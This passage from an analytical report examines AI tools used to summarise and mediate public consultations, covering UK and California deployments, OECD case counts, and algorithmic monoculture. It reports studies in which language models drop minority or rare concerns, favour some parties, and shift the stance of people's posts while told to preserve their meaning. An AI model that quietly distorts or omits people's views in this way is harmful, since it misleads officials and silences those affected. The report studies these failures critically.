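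Restoring the middle speakers also revealed a political bias: Phi-4's summaries represented left-of-centre parties more fully than others. Cunningham and colleagues couldn't detect any difference between parties in the original summaries because Phi-4 had left out so many speakers. The Claude models' summaries had the same bias. It came mostly from including more of what left-of-centre speakers had said, rather than from distorting what others had said, so a reader could check every sentence against the transcript, find no errors and still miss it.

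Hierarchical summaries still represented speeches less faithfully when the speeches were in languages with less text online, as judged by the size of their Wikipedia editions. This was true even when the models worked from the Parliament's official English translations. The translators may already have lost some of the meaning, and the scoring method is also less reliable in those languages.

The two studies probably disagree about order because their material differs. If 60 people say that tipping has got out of hand, a summary based on any few of their comments can represent them all. A parliamentary speech is longer and belongs to a named speaker, so no other speech can represent it. A rare concern in a consultation is more like the speech, since only a few comments mention it. The Department for Transport's tool shuffles the comments and processes them several times, which should keep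 the same ones from being in the middle every time.

### What staff manage without AI

A summary that misses a quarter of the themes should be compared with what a ministry can manage without software, since it can't have experts read every response at leisure. The Department for Transport runs about 55 consultations a year, and sorting the comments by hand can take months and usually uses more than half of a consultation's budget. Under its guidance, analysts draw up their list of themes from 100 to 200 responses. In very large consultations, some government teams never analyse the remaining responses in full. *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking*, the Consult project's own page, estimates that the government spends £20 million a year on this work and reports that early tests suggested Consult would be 400 times cheaper.

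Sampling is a reasonable way to find common themes. The department calculates that an official who reads 120 of 5,000 responses can be about 95% sure of seeing all 15 main themes, if each appears in at least 5% of responses. But only 2% of responses mention the minibuses. A random sample of 120 would include two or three of these on average, with a 9% chance of including none and a 57% chance of including two or fewer.

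An experienced official who knows transport law might need only one parent's comment to see that the draft ban covers the minibus, and could fix it that afternoon. Software that looks for recurring themes is not designed to pick out a single comment like this. But it processes all 200 comments, while an official who reads only a sample could miss the one that matters. Neither evaluation compares people and software on rare concerns, so it is unclear which would find more of them.

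The Department for Transport compared how people and the tool sorted answers, using kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Over ten questions, people scored 0.52 against each other, and the tool scored 0.56 against people. Most of those people were trained crowd-workers. When two of the department's researchers independently sorted 50 answers to one question, they scored 0.77 against each other, and the tool scored only 0.60. Careful specialists may therefore still sort better than the tool, but 50 answers is a small test, and few ministries can afford specialists for every comment.

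The software's clearest benefit to a deliberative system is that it reduces decoupling, because a comment that nobody reads cannot affect a decision. The case for using it is strongest where officials would otherwise read only a small sample of the comments, or none. The case is weaker for a consultation with 300 comments, which one official could read in a few days, although some Department for Transport staff said the tool saved time even for consultations of that size.

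### Making omissions visible

In Reboot Democracy's *Democracy's Compression Problem* (2026), Beth Simone Noveck argues that every act of compression determines what an institution learns. She wants summaries that preserve disagreement and that people can trace back to the evidence and contest. Existing tools partly meet these goals.

**Links to sources** let readers check a claim against the comments behind it. Consult's dashboard gives officials access to the original answers, and the Department for Transport's tool also provides a reason for each theme it creates or merges. Such links protect well against invented or distorted claims but much less against omissions, because a missing theme has no link to follow.

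Links from each comment to its themes would help more. Both tools already record which themes they attached to each comment. If the ministry gave respondents that record, a parent could look up her own comment, find it filed under "exemptions" and complain. Officials could also read all 450 "none of the above" comments, which would take about two and a half hours at the 19 seconds that Consult's reviewers typically spent on an answer.

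**Separate reporting of rare views** shows officials points that a top-ten list would leave out. The Department for Transport's tool lists "golden insights", points that few people made but that could matter for policy. The minibuses would be a good candidate for this list. Officials approved 749 golden insights in the live pilots, compared with 480 main themes. A consultation on driving-test bookings produced an average of 64 per question, which is a lot to read, but far less than 25,600 responses.

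The department reports that the tool found 90% of the golden insights on the final lists, but this figure is of little use for judging what the tool missed. Officials looked for gaps by reading a random sample. If 20 people out of 25,600 had raised a concern, a sample of 120 would have only about a 9% chance of including any of them. Officials can also drop a golden insight they consider unimportant, so respondents still depend on the officials' judgement.

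Participants can check AI summaries themselves, and they are the people best placed to notice an omission. Consultation Guru's *AI can hear what is said. But who is it listening to …?* (2026) describes Dembrane, a Dutch tool for meetings. Participants record their small-group discussions on their phones, and the software produces an analysis while they are still in the room, so they can challenge and correct it.

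This is harder with 10,000 people who answered an online form, but a ministry could send them the draft summary and ask them to rate how well it reflects their view, much as raters did for DeliberationBank. The ministry should look at the low scores as well as the average. If 9,800 people gave the summary four out of five and the 200 parents gave it one, the average would still be 3.94. Someone would have to read the parents' comments to find out what was missing.

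As with Polis, none of these checks can make up for people who never took part.

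## How widely governments use these tools and whether they act on the results

Public bodies and civic groups in at least 22 countries have used AI to involve citizens in policy. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Citizen Participation* (2026) collects 50 such cases and sorts the tools into nine types by function. A policy brief with the same title from the foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung (2026) gives the number of cases of each type.

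Sense-making is the most common type, with 15 cases. Virtual assistance, meaning chatbots that answer questions about a policy or a consultation, has nine, and automatic translation has eight. The other six types have two to four cases each, 18 in total. They are facilitation, moderation, transcription, simulation, help with writing and adapting information, and "participation architecture", the OECD's term for platforms such as Polis that structure a whole discussion. The OECD classifies the Habermas Machine as facilitation, so mediators of that kind are rare even in a collection compiled to find uses of AI. The counts add up to 50, so each case apparently appears only once, although many of the tools have several functions.

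These numbers don't measure how common the tools are. The OECD's researchers found the cases through desk research and warn that their findings don't generalise. Documented projects were easier to find, and a council that tried a tool and dropped it probably left little trace. Some of the OECD's examples are not government use. A New York non-profit, for instance, built FloodGen as an advocacy tool to show residents what a flood would look like. Others were trials, such as a 2021 experiment with summaries on Madrid's participation platform.

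The British government runs about 600 consultations a year, according to the OECD, and a useful measure of how common these tools are would be how many of those consultations used AI to read the answers. The OECD gives only a general impression. It finds that governments mostly adopt the tools ad hoc or in pilots and that local governments lead, though a growing number of national governments are working on coordinated strategies.

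### Los Angeles after the fires

In February 2025, a month after the Eaton and Palisades fires, California launched Engaged California, a programme for online public discussion. Its first subject was how Los Angeles should recover. The state has published enough about that discussion for outsiders to follow it from the first comments to the official response.

The first phase ran from March to 16 May. According to Engaged California's *Surfacing top issues for rebuilding LA*, participants rated the importance of ten topics and wrote comments, and staff used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet to find themes. The staff worded their instructions to the model in several ways and focused on answers that came up every time. This is a sensible guard against themes that result only from a prompt's phrasing, but it could also filter out a rare concern that appeared in the model's output under only one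 wording.

A group of policy, disaster-relief and community leaders then used generative AI and their own expertise to turn 1,289 comments into 19 policy options. In the second phase, participants discussed these online and voted on them. Engaged California's *LA aligns on recovery plans* reports 3,977 votes and an action plan with five priorities:

| Priority | Average support |
|---|---|
| Bury power lines and make equipment safer | 92% |
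| Improve water systems for firefighting | 87% |
| Strengthen emergency communications | 86% |
| Help people find financial support | 82% |
| Provide staff to guide people through permits | 82% |

The number of people involved is harder to establish. The Santa Monica Daily Press article *Newsom calls on fire survivors to help shape rebuilding* cites a Governor's Office figure of more than 8,000 sign-ups. The California Office of Data and Innovation's *LA wildfire survivors align on action plan to rebuild* reports that the state invited more than 3,000 affected residents. An opinion article in the Miami Herald says more than 900 people logged on, but the state's summaries count comments and votes, not people. The 3,977 votes average about 209 for each of the 19 options, so the 92% support for burying power lines is probably based on a few hundred votes.

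The participants were unpaid adults who chose to join, and many had recently lost their homes. Weinberg (2025), in *The Promise and Potential of Engaged California*, thinks the pilot did reasonably well at reaching a diverse group in the time available, but that a truly representative mix is still essential. He writes for Carnegie California, part of a think tank that partnered in the pilot, so his reservations carry more weight than his praise. He also says that a brief, text-only exchange suited displaced and traumatised people, but that such exchanges are generally not enough to resolve complex trade-offs.

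The results support him on this. The first phase had revealed several conflicts, including whether new homes should use gas, whether to allow denser housing, and whether people should rebuild in the most dangerous places at all. The state said the second phase would tackle these harder questions, but none of the five priorities settles any of them. Burying power lines is popular, but the priority doesn't cover who should pay for it, which the first phase had also left open.

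### What the state did in response

The state lists many actions under each priority. For power lines, the first one listed is an executive order to speed up the work, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in March 2025. That was at least six weeks before the first phase ended, so the votes can't have caused it. Early comments could conceivably have reached the Governor in time, but the state doesn't claim they did. The Miami Herald article still gives the power lines as its first example of how the plan is "visibly shaping decisions".

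In the plan, participants had asked for a catalogue of grants, loans and aid programmes. The state's response instead lists $3 billion in federal assistance and loans, more than $100 million in mortgage relief and more than $50 million from a county fund, though that money may well have mattered more to survivors than a catalogue would have. Los Angeles County came closer to the request by promising to connect residents to services that help with financing and permits.

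The closest thing to a traceable change involves renters. The state reports that officials listened when renters asked not to be left out, and that the county's recovery fund includes direct rental assistance. Showing that the renters influenced the fund would require knowing when the county decided to include the assistance and whether it had planned to anyway.

Officials and survivors probably wanted many of the same things after a disaster like this. A government that had never consulted survivors would still have looked at power lines, water pressure and evacuation alerts. The consultation may have changed the order or details of officials' work, but the published record doesn't show that it did.

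Claims about the pilot have grown since then, as claims about vTaiwan's success rate did. In October 2026, *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026) said the pilot had involved "thousands of local voices" and produced 19 recommendations. These 19 were the options put to a vote, and only five became priorities.

### Two more consultations in California

The programme's second consultation asked state employees how to make government more efficient. Over ten weeks in late 2025, 1,469 employees left 2,477 comments. The California Office of Data and Innovation's *How we used AI to lift the voices of California state employees* reports that the team planned to rank the most popular solutions, so it had a language model extract a problem and a solution from each comment. But employees wrote long answers with several ideas, full of context and internal acronyms,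 and the extracted solutions were too different to match and count.

The team gave up on the ranking and sorted the comments into 10 themes and 65 subthemes instead. Researchers categorised a random sample by hand, and the model then labelled the rest. The model sometimes assigned all 65 subthemes to a comment it couldn't classify, so the team rewrote the model's instructions and labelled the last difficult cases by hand.

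Dropping the ranking was honest, and readers got a set of comments they could search, but it made the comments' influence harder to trace. Almost any later efficiency measure will match one of the 65 subthemes, whereas a ranked list would have let anyone check whether the government adopted the first item. The office says employees' ideas are "already informing real programs" and names a fellowship scheme and a state website, but it doesn't link a particular comment to a particular change.

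The third consultation, on AI and the economy, opened to every Californian in May 2026. *Governor Newsom launches Engaged California statewide for the first time*, from the Governor's Office, describes two stages. Anyone could sign up and submit ideas, and a smaller group that reflected the state's workforce would then discuss them in live forums. This is a better design than the Los Angeles pilot's because only the first stage depends entirely on who volunteers. Jeffery Marino, who runs the Office of Data and Innovation, told Government Technology that the insights would depend on how well the state publicised the chance to take part.

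The consultation also had a stronger link to government than vTaiwan ever had. An executive order of 21 May directed departments to incorporate the consultation's findings "to the extent practicable", according to the California Office of Data and Innovation's *California wants to hear from you on AI*. That wording leaves each department to judge what is practicable.

The report came out on 13 October. Its three best-supported themes were holding AI companies accountable for harm, protecting people and the environment from AI's demand for resources, and setting rules for where and how people can use AI safely. Some participants were much more specific. One wanted companies to test models for bias before releasing them, which a legislator could turn into a bill more easily than "accountability". Newsom's office said the recommendations would help guide policy and add to the state's existing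 AI laws. It did not name any decision the recommendations had changed, but the report is less than two months old, and most departments would need longer to change a policy.

### Chile, Finland, Oregon and Cambridge

The OECD's other cases show a wide range of participants and tools, but its accounts mostly stop when the results come out.

| Place | Participants | What the AI did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
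| Chile, 2021 | 514 people, chosen to represent the country | Shared out speaking time | Three days of discussion on pensions and healthcare, organised with the Senate |
| Finland, 2024 | More than 18,000 in a public consultation | Mapped opinions with Polis | A picture of views on a range of policies |
| Deschutes County, Oregon, 2024 | 30 residents, selected after 12,500 invitations | Transcribed and helped to analyse discussions | 23 recommendations on youth homelessness |
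| Cambridge, UK, 2024 | Residents who answered a survey or commented on a map | Analysed comments | Five principles for neighbourhood design |

Cambridge comes closest to a complete path from comments to policy. The city drafted its five principles from the first round of answers, then asked residents for their views on the draft. The OECD doesn't say how many people answered or which principle would have been different without them. The only benefit it quantifies is the time saved by staff, based on an estimate by the council's consultation team that the software halved the time needed to analyse written contributions.

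The OECD does not report that any decision changed in Chile, Finland or Oregon. This is weak evidence that none did, because its descriptions are short and meant to illustrate the tools. Finding out whether the Chilean discussions mattered would require comparing them with what the Senate later did about pensions.

Even a clear match there would be weak evidence of the AI's effect. A representative group of 514 people spent three days on the subject, and the software was meant to give them equal time and encourage the quieter ones to speak. If senators took up the group's ideas, most of the credit would probably belong to the forum. Measuring the software's contribution would require comparing similar groups with human facilitators or no facilitators. The same problem arises in Oregon, where AI supported the human facilitators of a small assembly that could have met without it.

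### A gap that software cannot close

The OECD concludes from the research literature that neither AI nor other digital technology can fix the disconnection between citizen participation and decisions. It blames the disconnection on a lack of political will, on one-off exercises outside normal policymaking, and on consultations that governments run only because the law requires them.

This is decoupling, and it can occur at more than one point. Suppose the ministry from the previous section gets an excellent summary of its 10,000 comments, with the minibus problem on the first page. The software has brought the parents' concern from public space to an official's desk. But if the minister has already announced the ban and doesn't want to reopen it, the concern won't affect the decision, however good the summary is.

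Eric Gordon, who has spent nearly two decades designing public meetings and other ways for local governments to involve residents, thinks governments often fail to act on what residents tell them. In *Governments Can Use AI to Repair Public Trust*, Gordon (2026) writes that once governments have gathered public input, they "are not inclined to do anything with it". In his experience, holding a meeting brings political benefits, but analysing what people said there brings very few. He adds that institutions fear being held to account for what they hear. If he is right, some officials may prefer a vague record of a public meeting to a clear one, because a vague record is easier to ignore. This is one practitioner's opinion, and he gives no figures for how often governments ignore the input they gather.

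The OECD's conclusion is probably too broad in one respect, since sense-making software does help when nobody has time to read the public's input. It can't help when officials have read the input but don't want to act on it or lack the authority to. A government that buys the software should therefore know which problem it has. If officials won't or can't act, cheaper analysis could make matters worse by making it easier to run more consultations. The OECD already warns of "consultation fatigue" when several institutions ask the public about overlapping subjects.

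Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, also thinks the main constraints are political and bureaucratic, and that the tools for large-scale deliberation already exist. He would rather spend money on skilled public staff, auditing and standards than on more capable AI. He does think AI could help with decoupling in one way, by comparing what participants recommended with what the government later decided and publishing the result. This would reveal gaps between recommendations and decisions sooner, but would not require a government to close them.

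Many people already expect their government to ignore their views. In the OECD's 2023 survey on trust, just over a third of respondents thought that their government would change a policy in response to majority opinion, and fewer than a third thought that it would adopt the opinions expressed in a public consultation. Both figures were lower than in 2021. Respondents may be too pessimistic, but people who expect their comments to have no effect have little reason to write them.

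Expectations also seem to matter for trust. In an OECD survey cited by Bertelsmann Stiftung, 69% of people who felt they had a say in government decisions had high trust in their government, compared with 22% of those who didn't. This doesn't prove that giving people a say would raise trust, because people who already trust the government may be more likely to believe that it listens.

### Whether AI puts people off

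Using AI could also affect who takes part. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, tested this in a survey experiment with 1,850 people in Germany, selected to match the adult population by age, gender, region and education. Each person read about six tasks involved in running a public discussion, such as summarising contributions, checking facts or moderating the tone, drawn at random from a list of twelve. Humans would do three of the tasks and AI the other three. After each description, people rated how interested they would be in joining such a session and how good they expected it to be.

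People were less interested when AI did the task, a difference the researchers call an "AI penalty". The penalty was 0.30 points when the average rating was 3.95. This is a small effect, about 15% of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how much answers vary. Expected quality fell by 0.29 points.

The penalty varied widely between people. Those who saw great benefits and few risks in AI showed little or no penalty. The published estimates imply a penalty of about 0.47 points for someone whose sense of AI's risks is one standard deviation above average, and about 0.13 for someone one standard deviation below. General attitudes to technology made no clear difference. Education and income did not affect people's interest in taking part, though the researchers suspect that money and time would matter more if people had to attend in person. They warn of a new divide in participation, based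 on what people think of AI.

People were especially wary of using AI to summarise contributions, structure arguments and combine opinions, but minded it much less for checking facts. This part of the analysis was exploratory, but it is awkward for governments because such sense-making is the most common use in the OECD's collection. The OECD also advises governments to be open about their use of AI, to avoid public resistance. The German results suggest that openness may deter some participants. Secrecy would hardly be better, because people who found out later would have good reason to distrust the whole exercise. The OECD recommends low-tech alternatives for people with limited digital access, and these could also serve people who don't want their comments processed by AI.

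The experiment was limited to one country in February 2025, and saying they would join a hypothetical session did not commit participants to anything. Its result also seems to conflict with the British experiments on the Habermas Machine, whose participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (Sharoff, 2026) compares the two studies and notes that the Germans never saw any AI output, but it adds no new measurements of willingness. Both results could easily be true. The British participants had already agreed to take part, and people who stay away because of AI never get to find out that they like what it writes.

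Attitudes to AI may also have shifted since the experiment. Gordon cites a 2026 Pew Research Center survey in which 63% of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly. The survey covered a different question in a different country, so it can't be used to update the German estimate, but it suggests that the group most likely to be put off is not small.

If people who distrust AI were less willing to join California's consultation on AI because the process used it, the state heard too little from those with the strongest worries. Some evidently did take part, since the leading themes were accountability, environmental protection and safety rules, but support for these might have been even stronger if more had joined.

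### Reaching people who did not take part

Even the largest of these exercises involves a tiny share of the public. The 18,000 people in Finland's consultation made up about 0.3% of the population, but any resulting policy affects everyone else too. The OECD notes that discussions in participation exercises are often isolated from wider public debate. This isolation is another form of decoupling because it cuts a forum off from other citizens, who might correct its conclusions or take up its arguments.

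In one of the OECD's examples, Austria's citizens' assembly on the climate used Polis in 2022 to get reactions to its draft recommendations, and about 6,000 people responded. This let the public object before the assembly had finished. The OECD doesn't say whether the assembly changed any recommendation as a result.

In France, the Economic, Social and Environmental Council adopted Panoramic.AI in 2024 to make the records of a citizens' convention on the end of life more accessible. Anyone can ask it a question in ordinary language and get an answer that refers to videos and written records of the sessions. A person who disagreed with the convention could use it to find out how members had dealt with an objection, which a list of conclusions wouldn't tell them. But the tool is useful only to people who already know about the convention and care enough to ask. To learn whether the results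 reached the rest of the public, organisers would have to survey people who hadn't taken part about what they had heard and whether they accepted it. The OECD cites no such survey for either case.

### What is known about uptake and influence

There is good evidence that governments at every level are trying these tools, mostly to read and sort what people write. Nobody has shown what share of consultations use them, or how many pilots lead to routine use. Even simple participation figures require careful interpretation, as the counts from Los Angeles show.

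There is much less evidence on whether these tools influence government decisions. No one has shown that a government in any of these deployments made a decision it would not otherwise have made, and the organisers mostly didn't record what officials had intended beforehand.

California may soon produce better evidence. AB 2103, a bill to make Engaged California permanent, became law on 19 September 2026, according to CalMatters' *AB 2103* (2026). The California Assembly's *AB 2103* (2026), an analysis of the April version, says the Office of Data and Innovation would have to report to a legislative committee every year on who took part in each deliberation, what they recommended, and what had happened to the previous year's deliberations. The main provisions don't require agencies to accept a recommendation or explain why they rejected it, so the link between deliberation and government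 action remains weaker than in Belgium's German-speaking Community.

A yearly follow-up would at least make it harder to drop recommendations without anyone noticing. It would be more informative if agencies also recorded their plans before seeing the results. Readers could then distinguish an order the Governor was going to sign anyway from one he signed because of what people said.

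## What happens when many forums rely on the same model

Governments have mostly tried AI tools one consultation at a time. If the tools become routine, many of them may run on the same few language models. Researchers use the term *algorithmic monoculture* for many separate decisions depending on the same algorithm or model. The worry for a deliberative system is tight coupling, where an error spreads and no part of the system can correct it. AI tools could cause tight coupling in three ways, and each needs a different remedy.

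*Pass-through* happens when a tool's output goes straight into a decision with no independent check. Suppose the transport ministry drafts its ban on heavy vehicles directly from an AI summary of the 10,000 comments. If the summary leaves out the minibuses that take disabled children to school, the law will probably leave them out too. This can happen even with one forum and one tool. A different model might leave out a different concern, so the ministry needs somebody with the time and authority to question the summary.

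*Shared error* can occur only across several forums. For example, the ministry, a parliamentary committee and a citizens' assembly might all study the same comments and overlook the minibuses because their software uses the same model.

*Feedback* happens when citizens, mediators and officials all use the same model and its output becomes its input. A father might have a chatbot polish his comment, and the ministry might summarise that comment with the same model. Another father might then ask the chatbot what people are saying before he writes his own. After a few rounds, it would be hard to tell how much of the apparent public opinion came from the public.

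### One missed concern in three forums

Suppose the ministry, the committee and the assembly each have a 10% chance of missing the minibus problem. If their errors are independent, all three miss it once in 1,000 cases. If they share a model and therefore make identical errors, all three miss it once in 10 cases.

| Outcome | Independent errors | Identical errors |
|---|---|---|
| All three notice the problem | 72.9% | 90% |
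| Some notice it and some miss it | 27% | 0% |
| All three miss it | 0.1% | 10% |
| Average number of misses | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Sharing a model doesn't change the average number of misses, and it raises the chance that every forum notices the problem. But it rules out cases where only some forums miss the problem and the others could tell them about it.

The harm therefore depends on whether a forum that catches a problem would have corrected the ones that missed it. If the ministry reads the other two reports and acts on them, independent errors cut its failure rate from one in 10 to one in 1,000. If it doesn't read them, it misses the problem 10% of the time whether or not the forums share a model. So a shared model does the most harm in a well-connected system, and much less in one that already suffers from decoupling.

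If three towns each wrote their own traffic rule, sharing a model would not change the average number of mistakes they made. But if the shared model led them all to make the same errors, families with disabled children would lose in all three towns or in none. If they lost in all three, they couldn't point to a neighbouring town that had got it right.

Real models probably fall between these extremes. If the three forums' errors are identical in half of all cases and independent in the rest, all three miss the problem about once in 20 cases. That is half as often as with a fully shared model, but about 50 times as often as with independent errors.

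### How often models make the same mistake

Models from different companies share many errors on test questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 questions, each with three wrong answers. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, against 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In a second set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. If a government buys only the best models, their errors may therefore be less independent than it would expect from the number of suppliers.

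Forecasts show a similar pattern. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) had three models from different companies predict the answers to 568 yes-or-no questions about world events. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 1 means they rose and fell together perfectly. Spiro compares this with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. The measure exaggerates the problem, because two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any bias. The models, which include GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, are also old.

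Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, show that findings of excess agreement between models depend heavily on the method. Two models that both succeed on easy questions and fail on hard ones will agree more than their overall accuracy predicts, even if neither influences the other. When they allowed for each question's difficulty, most of the excess agreement in the same kind of data shrank, and some of it reversed.

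Jo and colleagues also found the opposite danger, that researchers can miss correlation between models. Researchers estimate a question's difficulty from how many models get it wrong, so a mistake that all the models share can look like the result of a hard question. When Jo and colleagues analysed OpenAI's models alone, the models hardly seemed correlated, but the correlation appeared once they added other companies' models. In the larger dataset, models also clustered by who had made them and how, and Jo and colleagues conclude that some monoculture exists there.

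If a rare concern is hard for every model to detect, all three forums can miss it, and that matters more to a forum than whether statisticians would call the shared miss monoculture. The cause does matter for choosing a remedy. Switching models may not help if the concern is hard for all of them, but an official who knows transport law might spot it easily.

None of these tests involved summarising public comments. The closest evidence comes from Zhu and colleagues, who found that all 18 models they tested represented minority opinions less well than other opinions. That suggests a common weakness, but it doesn't show that the models neglected the same people's comments.

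### What carries over from hiring

Much of the theory about monoculture concerns hiring. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, imagine two firms that each hire one person from the same pool, choosing in random order. Each can rank the candidates itself or use an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking.

If two firms use the same algorithm to rank candidates, the firm that chooses second gets the second name on the shared list, whereas its own ranking would have given it a fresh judgement. Kleinberg and Raghavan assume that when two equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the top candidate on either list is better on average than the runner-up on that list. Under this assumption, a firm choosing second would prefer an independent ranking to an equally accurate shared one.

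"Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare" proves that two competing firms can both rationally adopt an algorithm more accurate than their own rankings and still hire worse people overall. Suppose the algorithm is just accurate enough that a firm whose rival uses it does equally well with the algorithm or its own ranking. A firm using its own ranking does worse when its rival uses the algorithm than when its rival doesn't, because the better-informed rival takes more of the strongest candidates. So when both firms use the algorithm, each does worse than if neither did. Making the algorithm very slightly more accurate gives each firm a reason to adopt it but leaves most of the joint loss in place, so the harm can occur even when the algorithm works as expected.

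Raghavan has since co-written a defence of monoculture, *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026), which argues that most objections to it fail or are inconclusive. The most common objection is that a shared algorithm shuts the same people out everywhere. Hedden and Raghavan reply that if the number of jobs is fixed, so is the number of people left without one, and the runner-up at one firm gets hired by the next.

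This reply does not apply to deliberation, because the same concern can take a place in every forum's report. Suppose three forums each report their ten most important themes. If they all rank themes the same way, they report only ten themes in total, whereas different rankings could produce up to 30 and give the minibuses more chances to appear. Hedden and Raghavan accept that monoculture probably excludes more people in cases like this. Their example is film awards, where every jury can give its prize to the same actor.

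They also expect competition to limit the damage, since a firm that looks beyond the shared ranking can find good people its rivals missed. They cite a result showing that when firms choose freely between shared and independent rankings, the overall outcome is at least half as good as the best possible. Newspapers and campaign groups have a similar incentive, because they can use a grievance the government overlooked. A ministry gains much less from finding one, and if Gordon is right about officials' reluctance to hear public input, it may prefer not to look.

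Kleinberg and Raghavan's exact argument doesn't carry over either, because forums don't compete for a limited supply of concerns. But the incentive problem probably does. Each agency has a good reason to buy the most accurate model, and nobody is responsible for keeping errors independent across the system.

Perhaps the most compelling objection, according to Hedden and Raghavan, is that a shared algorithm may stop choosing a good option after an unlucky start. In one simulation, people take turns choosing between two options, and each picks the one with the better record so far. If the better option does badly in its first few trials, people may stop choosing it. When Hedden and Raghavan split the population into groups that couldn't see each other's results, society as a whole identified the better option more often, because each group gave it a separate chance.

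This problem seems worse for forums than for firms. Firms can't all hire the top candidate, so some have to try others. Nothing similar makes a forum consider an argument its model rated as marginal. If every forum uses that model, they can all set the argument aside, and nobody learns whether it would have persuaded anyone.

Hedden and Raghavan also point out that monoculture has an advantage, because a single algorithm may be easier to check for discrimination. If every British department used Consult and somebody found that it mishandled comments from disabled people, one correction could help all of them, whereas with ten different tools someone would have to find the fault ten times. But this helps only if somebody finds the fault, and one of the best ways to find it is for an independent forum to reach a different conclusion.

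### When a model's output comes back

HABERMOLT, a public platform built by Low and colleagues, shows part of the feedback route in operation. Each user hands their side of a deliberation to an AI agent, which interviews them and keeps notes. The agent can then join discussions while the user is away, write opinions from the notes, propose group statements and rank everyone's proposals. The platform uses the Schulze method to pick the winner. By their May 2026 report, it had 159 agents and 2,404 opinions in 140 deliberations.

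The platform runs on one model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, although users can also connect agents they run elsewhere. For agents hosted on the platform, the same model writes opinions, reads other agents' opinions and ranks the proposed statements. A language model also chooses which of an agent's actions to include in a weekly email that asks its user to check for misrepresentation.

The agents' opinions were rather alike. Opinions that agents wrote from their notes had an average similarity of 0.745 within a discussion, on a scale where 1 is identical in meaning, compared with 0.649 for opinions written after an interview on the topic. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions written from notes began with "Technical safety governance is". Longer notes did not make opinions more distinctive. Low and colleagues think the opinions may reflect the model's default view of a topic instead of the user's.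 The evidence is thin, because only 33 opinions followed a topic interview, and the people interviewed may have had more varied views to begin with.

Users can edit anything their agent writes, but only 8 of the 91 whose hosted agents had submitted opinions revised one. A user who reads the winning statement may also come to agree with it. The next interview would then record the statement's influence as the user's own view. People legitimately change their minds in deliberation, but Low and colleagues say the platform can't tell whether a revision reflects a change of mind or corrects an agent's mistake.

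HABERMOLT covers only part of the loop, because Low and colleagues do not report any officials acting on its results. In the full loop, officials would use the same model to read the winning statements and draft policies, and citizens would ask it to explain those policies.

### How a small shift can grow

Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) found in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* that when models edit people's writing, they often shift the opinions expressed in it in the same direction. Random shifts from a shared model would do less harm to collective opinion, because many would cancel out. The researchers gave nine models texts that people had written on 13 contested topics, including abortion, gun control and nuclear energy. The models turned each text into a social media post or improved an existing post, with instructions to preserve the author's meaning.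 Software then scored the stance of the original and the new version from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour).

Most models shifted posts on most topics in a consistent direction, and models from five different families mostly shifted them the same way. Gemma 3, for example, moved posts in favour of feminism and against atheism. Tsirtsis and colleagues suggest that the families may lean alike because their training data overlap. A model's stated opinion does not reliably predict its edits. When asked about atheism, the models gave favourable answers, but they tended to edit posts against it. These results depend on software to assess what a text expresses, and eight of the nine models were open-weight, so they may not represent the leading commercial systems.

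To see how such edits could affect a whole population, Tsirtsis and colleagues adapted a standard model of how opinions spread. At each step, people combine their initial opinion with the average opinion they see others express, after AI has edited it:

next opinion = λ × initial opinion + (1 − λ) × average edited opinion

edited opinion = m × opinion + (1 − m) × ν

Here λ is the weight people give to their own initial view, and m is the weight the original opinion keeps after editing. The AI's neutral point, ν, is the only opinion that editing leaves unchanged.

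Suppose everyone starts at 0.5, with λ = 0.3, m = 0.9 and ν = 0.7. Editing turns 0.5 into 0.52 (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.7), a shift of 0.02. After reading the edited posts, everyone moves to 0.514 (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.52). The AI then edits what they write from that new position, which moves everyone again. Opinions settle where another round changes nothing:

x = 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × (0.9x + 0.07)

The solution is about 0.538, so the population has moved by about 0.038, nearly twice the effect of one edit. In general, the multiplier on one edit's effect is (1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m)), which is 0.7/0.37 here. If people gave 60% of the weight to their initial view, the multiplier would be less than 1 and the final shift would be only 0.0125.

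Tsirtsis and colleagues also ran simulations on network data, including connections between about 80,000 Twitter users. When 60% of users edited their posts with Gemma 3, the final shift in opinion on abortion was up to 8.9 times the average effect of one edit. The connections and edits came from real data, but the users' opinions and responses were simulated.

This model describes a social network, so applying it to forums is an inference. People on a social network may read edited posts every day, whereas a citizens' assembly may meet for only a few weekends and its members can question each other directly. The calculation also assumes that people accept every edit. But a forum's group statement may influence its members more than a stranger's post would. The model is most relevant where people move repeatedly between forums, social media and chatbots, because they can carry the shift from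 each setting into the next.

### Whether this has happened

These studies show that models share errors and lean in similar directions, and they simulate what could follow. None of them observed tight coupling through a shared model in a real deliberative system.

Spiro's study comes closest to a field test of whether people absorb models' errors. It used 179 questions on Metaculus, a forecasting website, that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. The website's forecasts moved towards the models' predictions, but mostly because both were moving towards the truth. Any remaining influence was too small to distinguish from zero. The test was weak, with only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size Spiro estimated. Metaculus forecasters were also much more accurate than the models, so they had little reason to copy them. People answering a consultation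 about an unfamiliar subject might rely on a chatbot much more.

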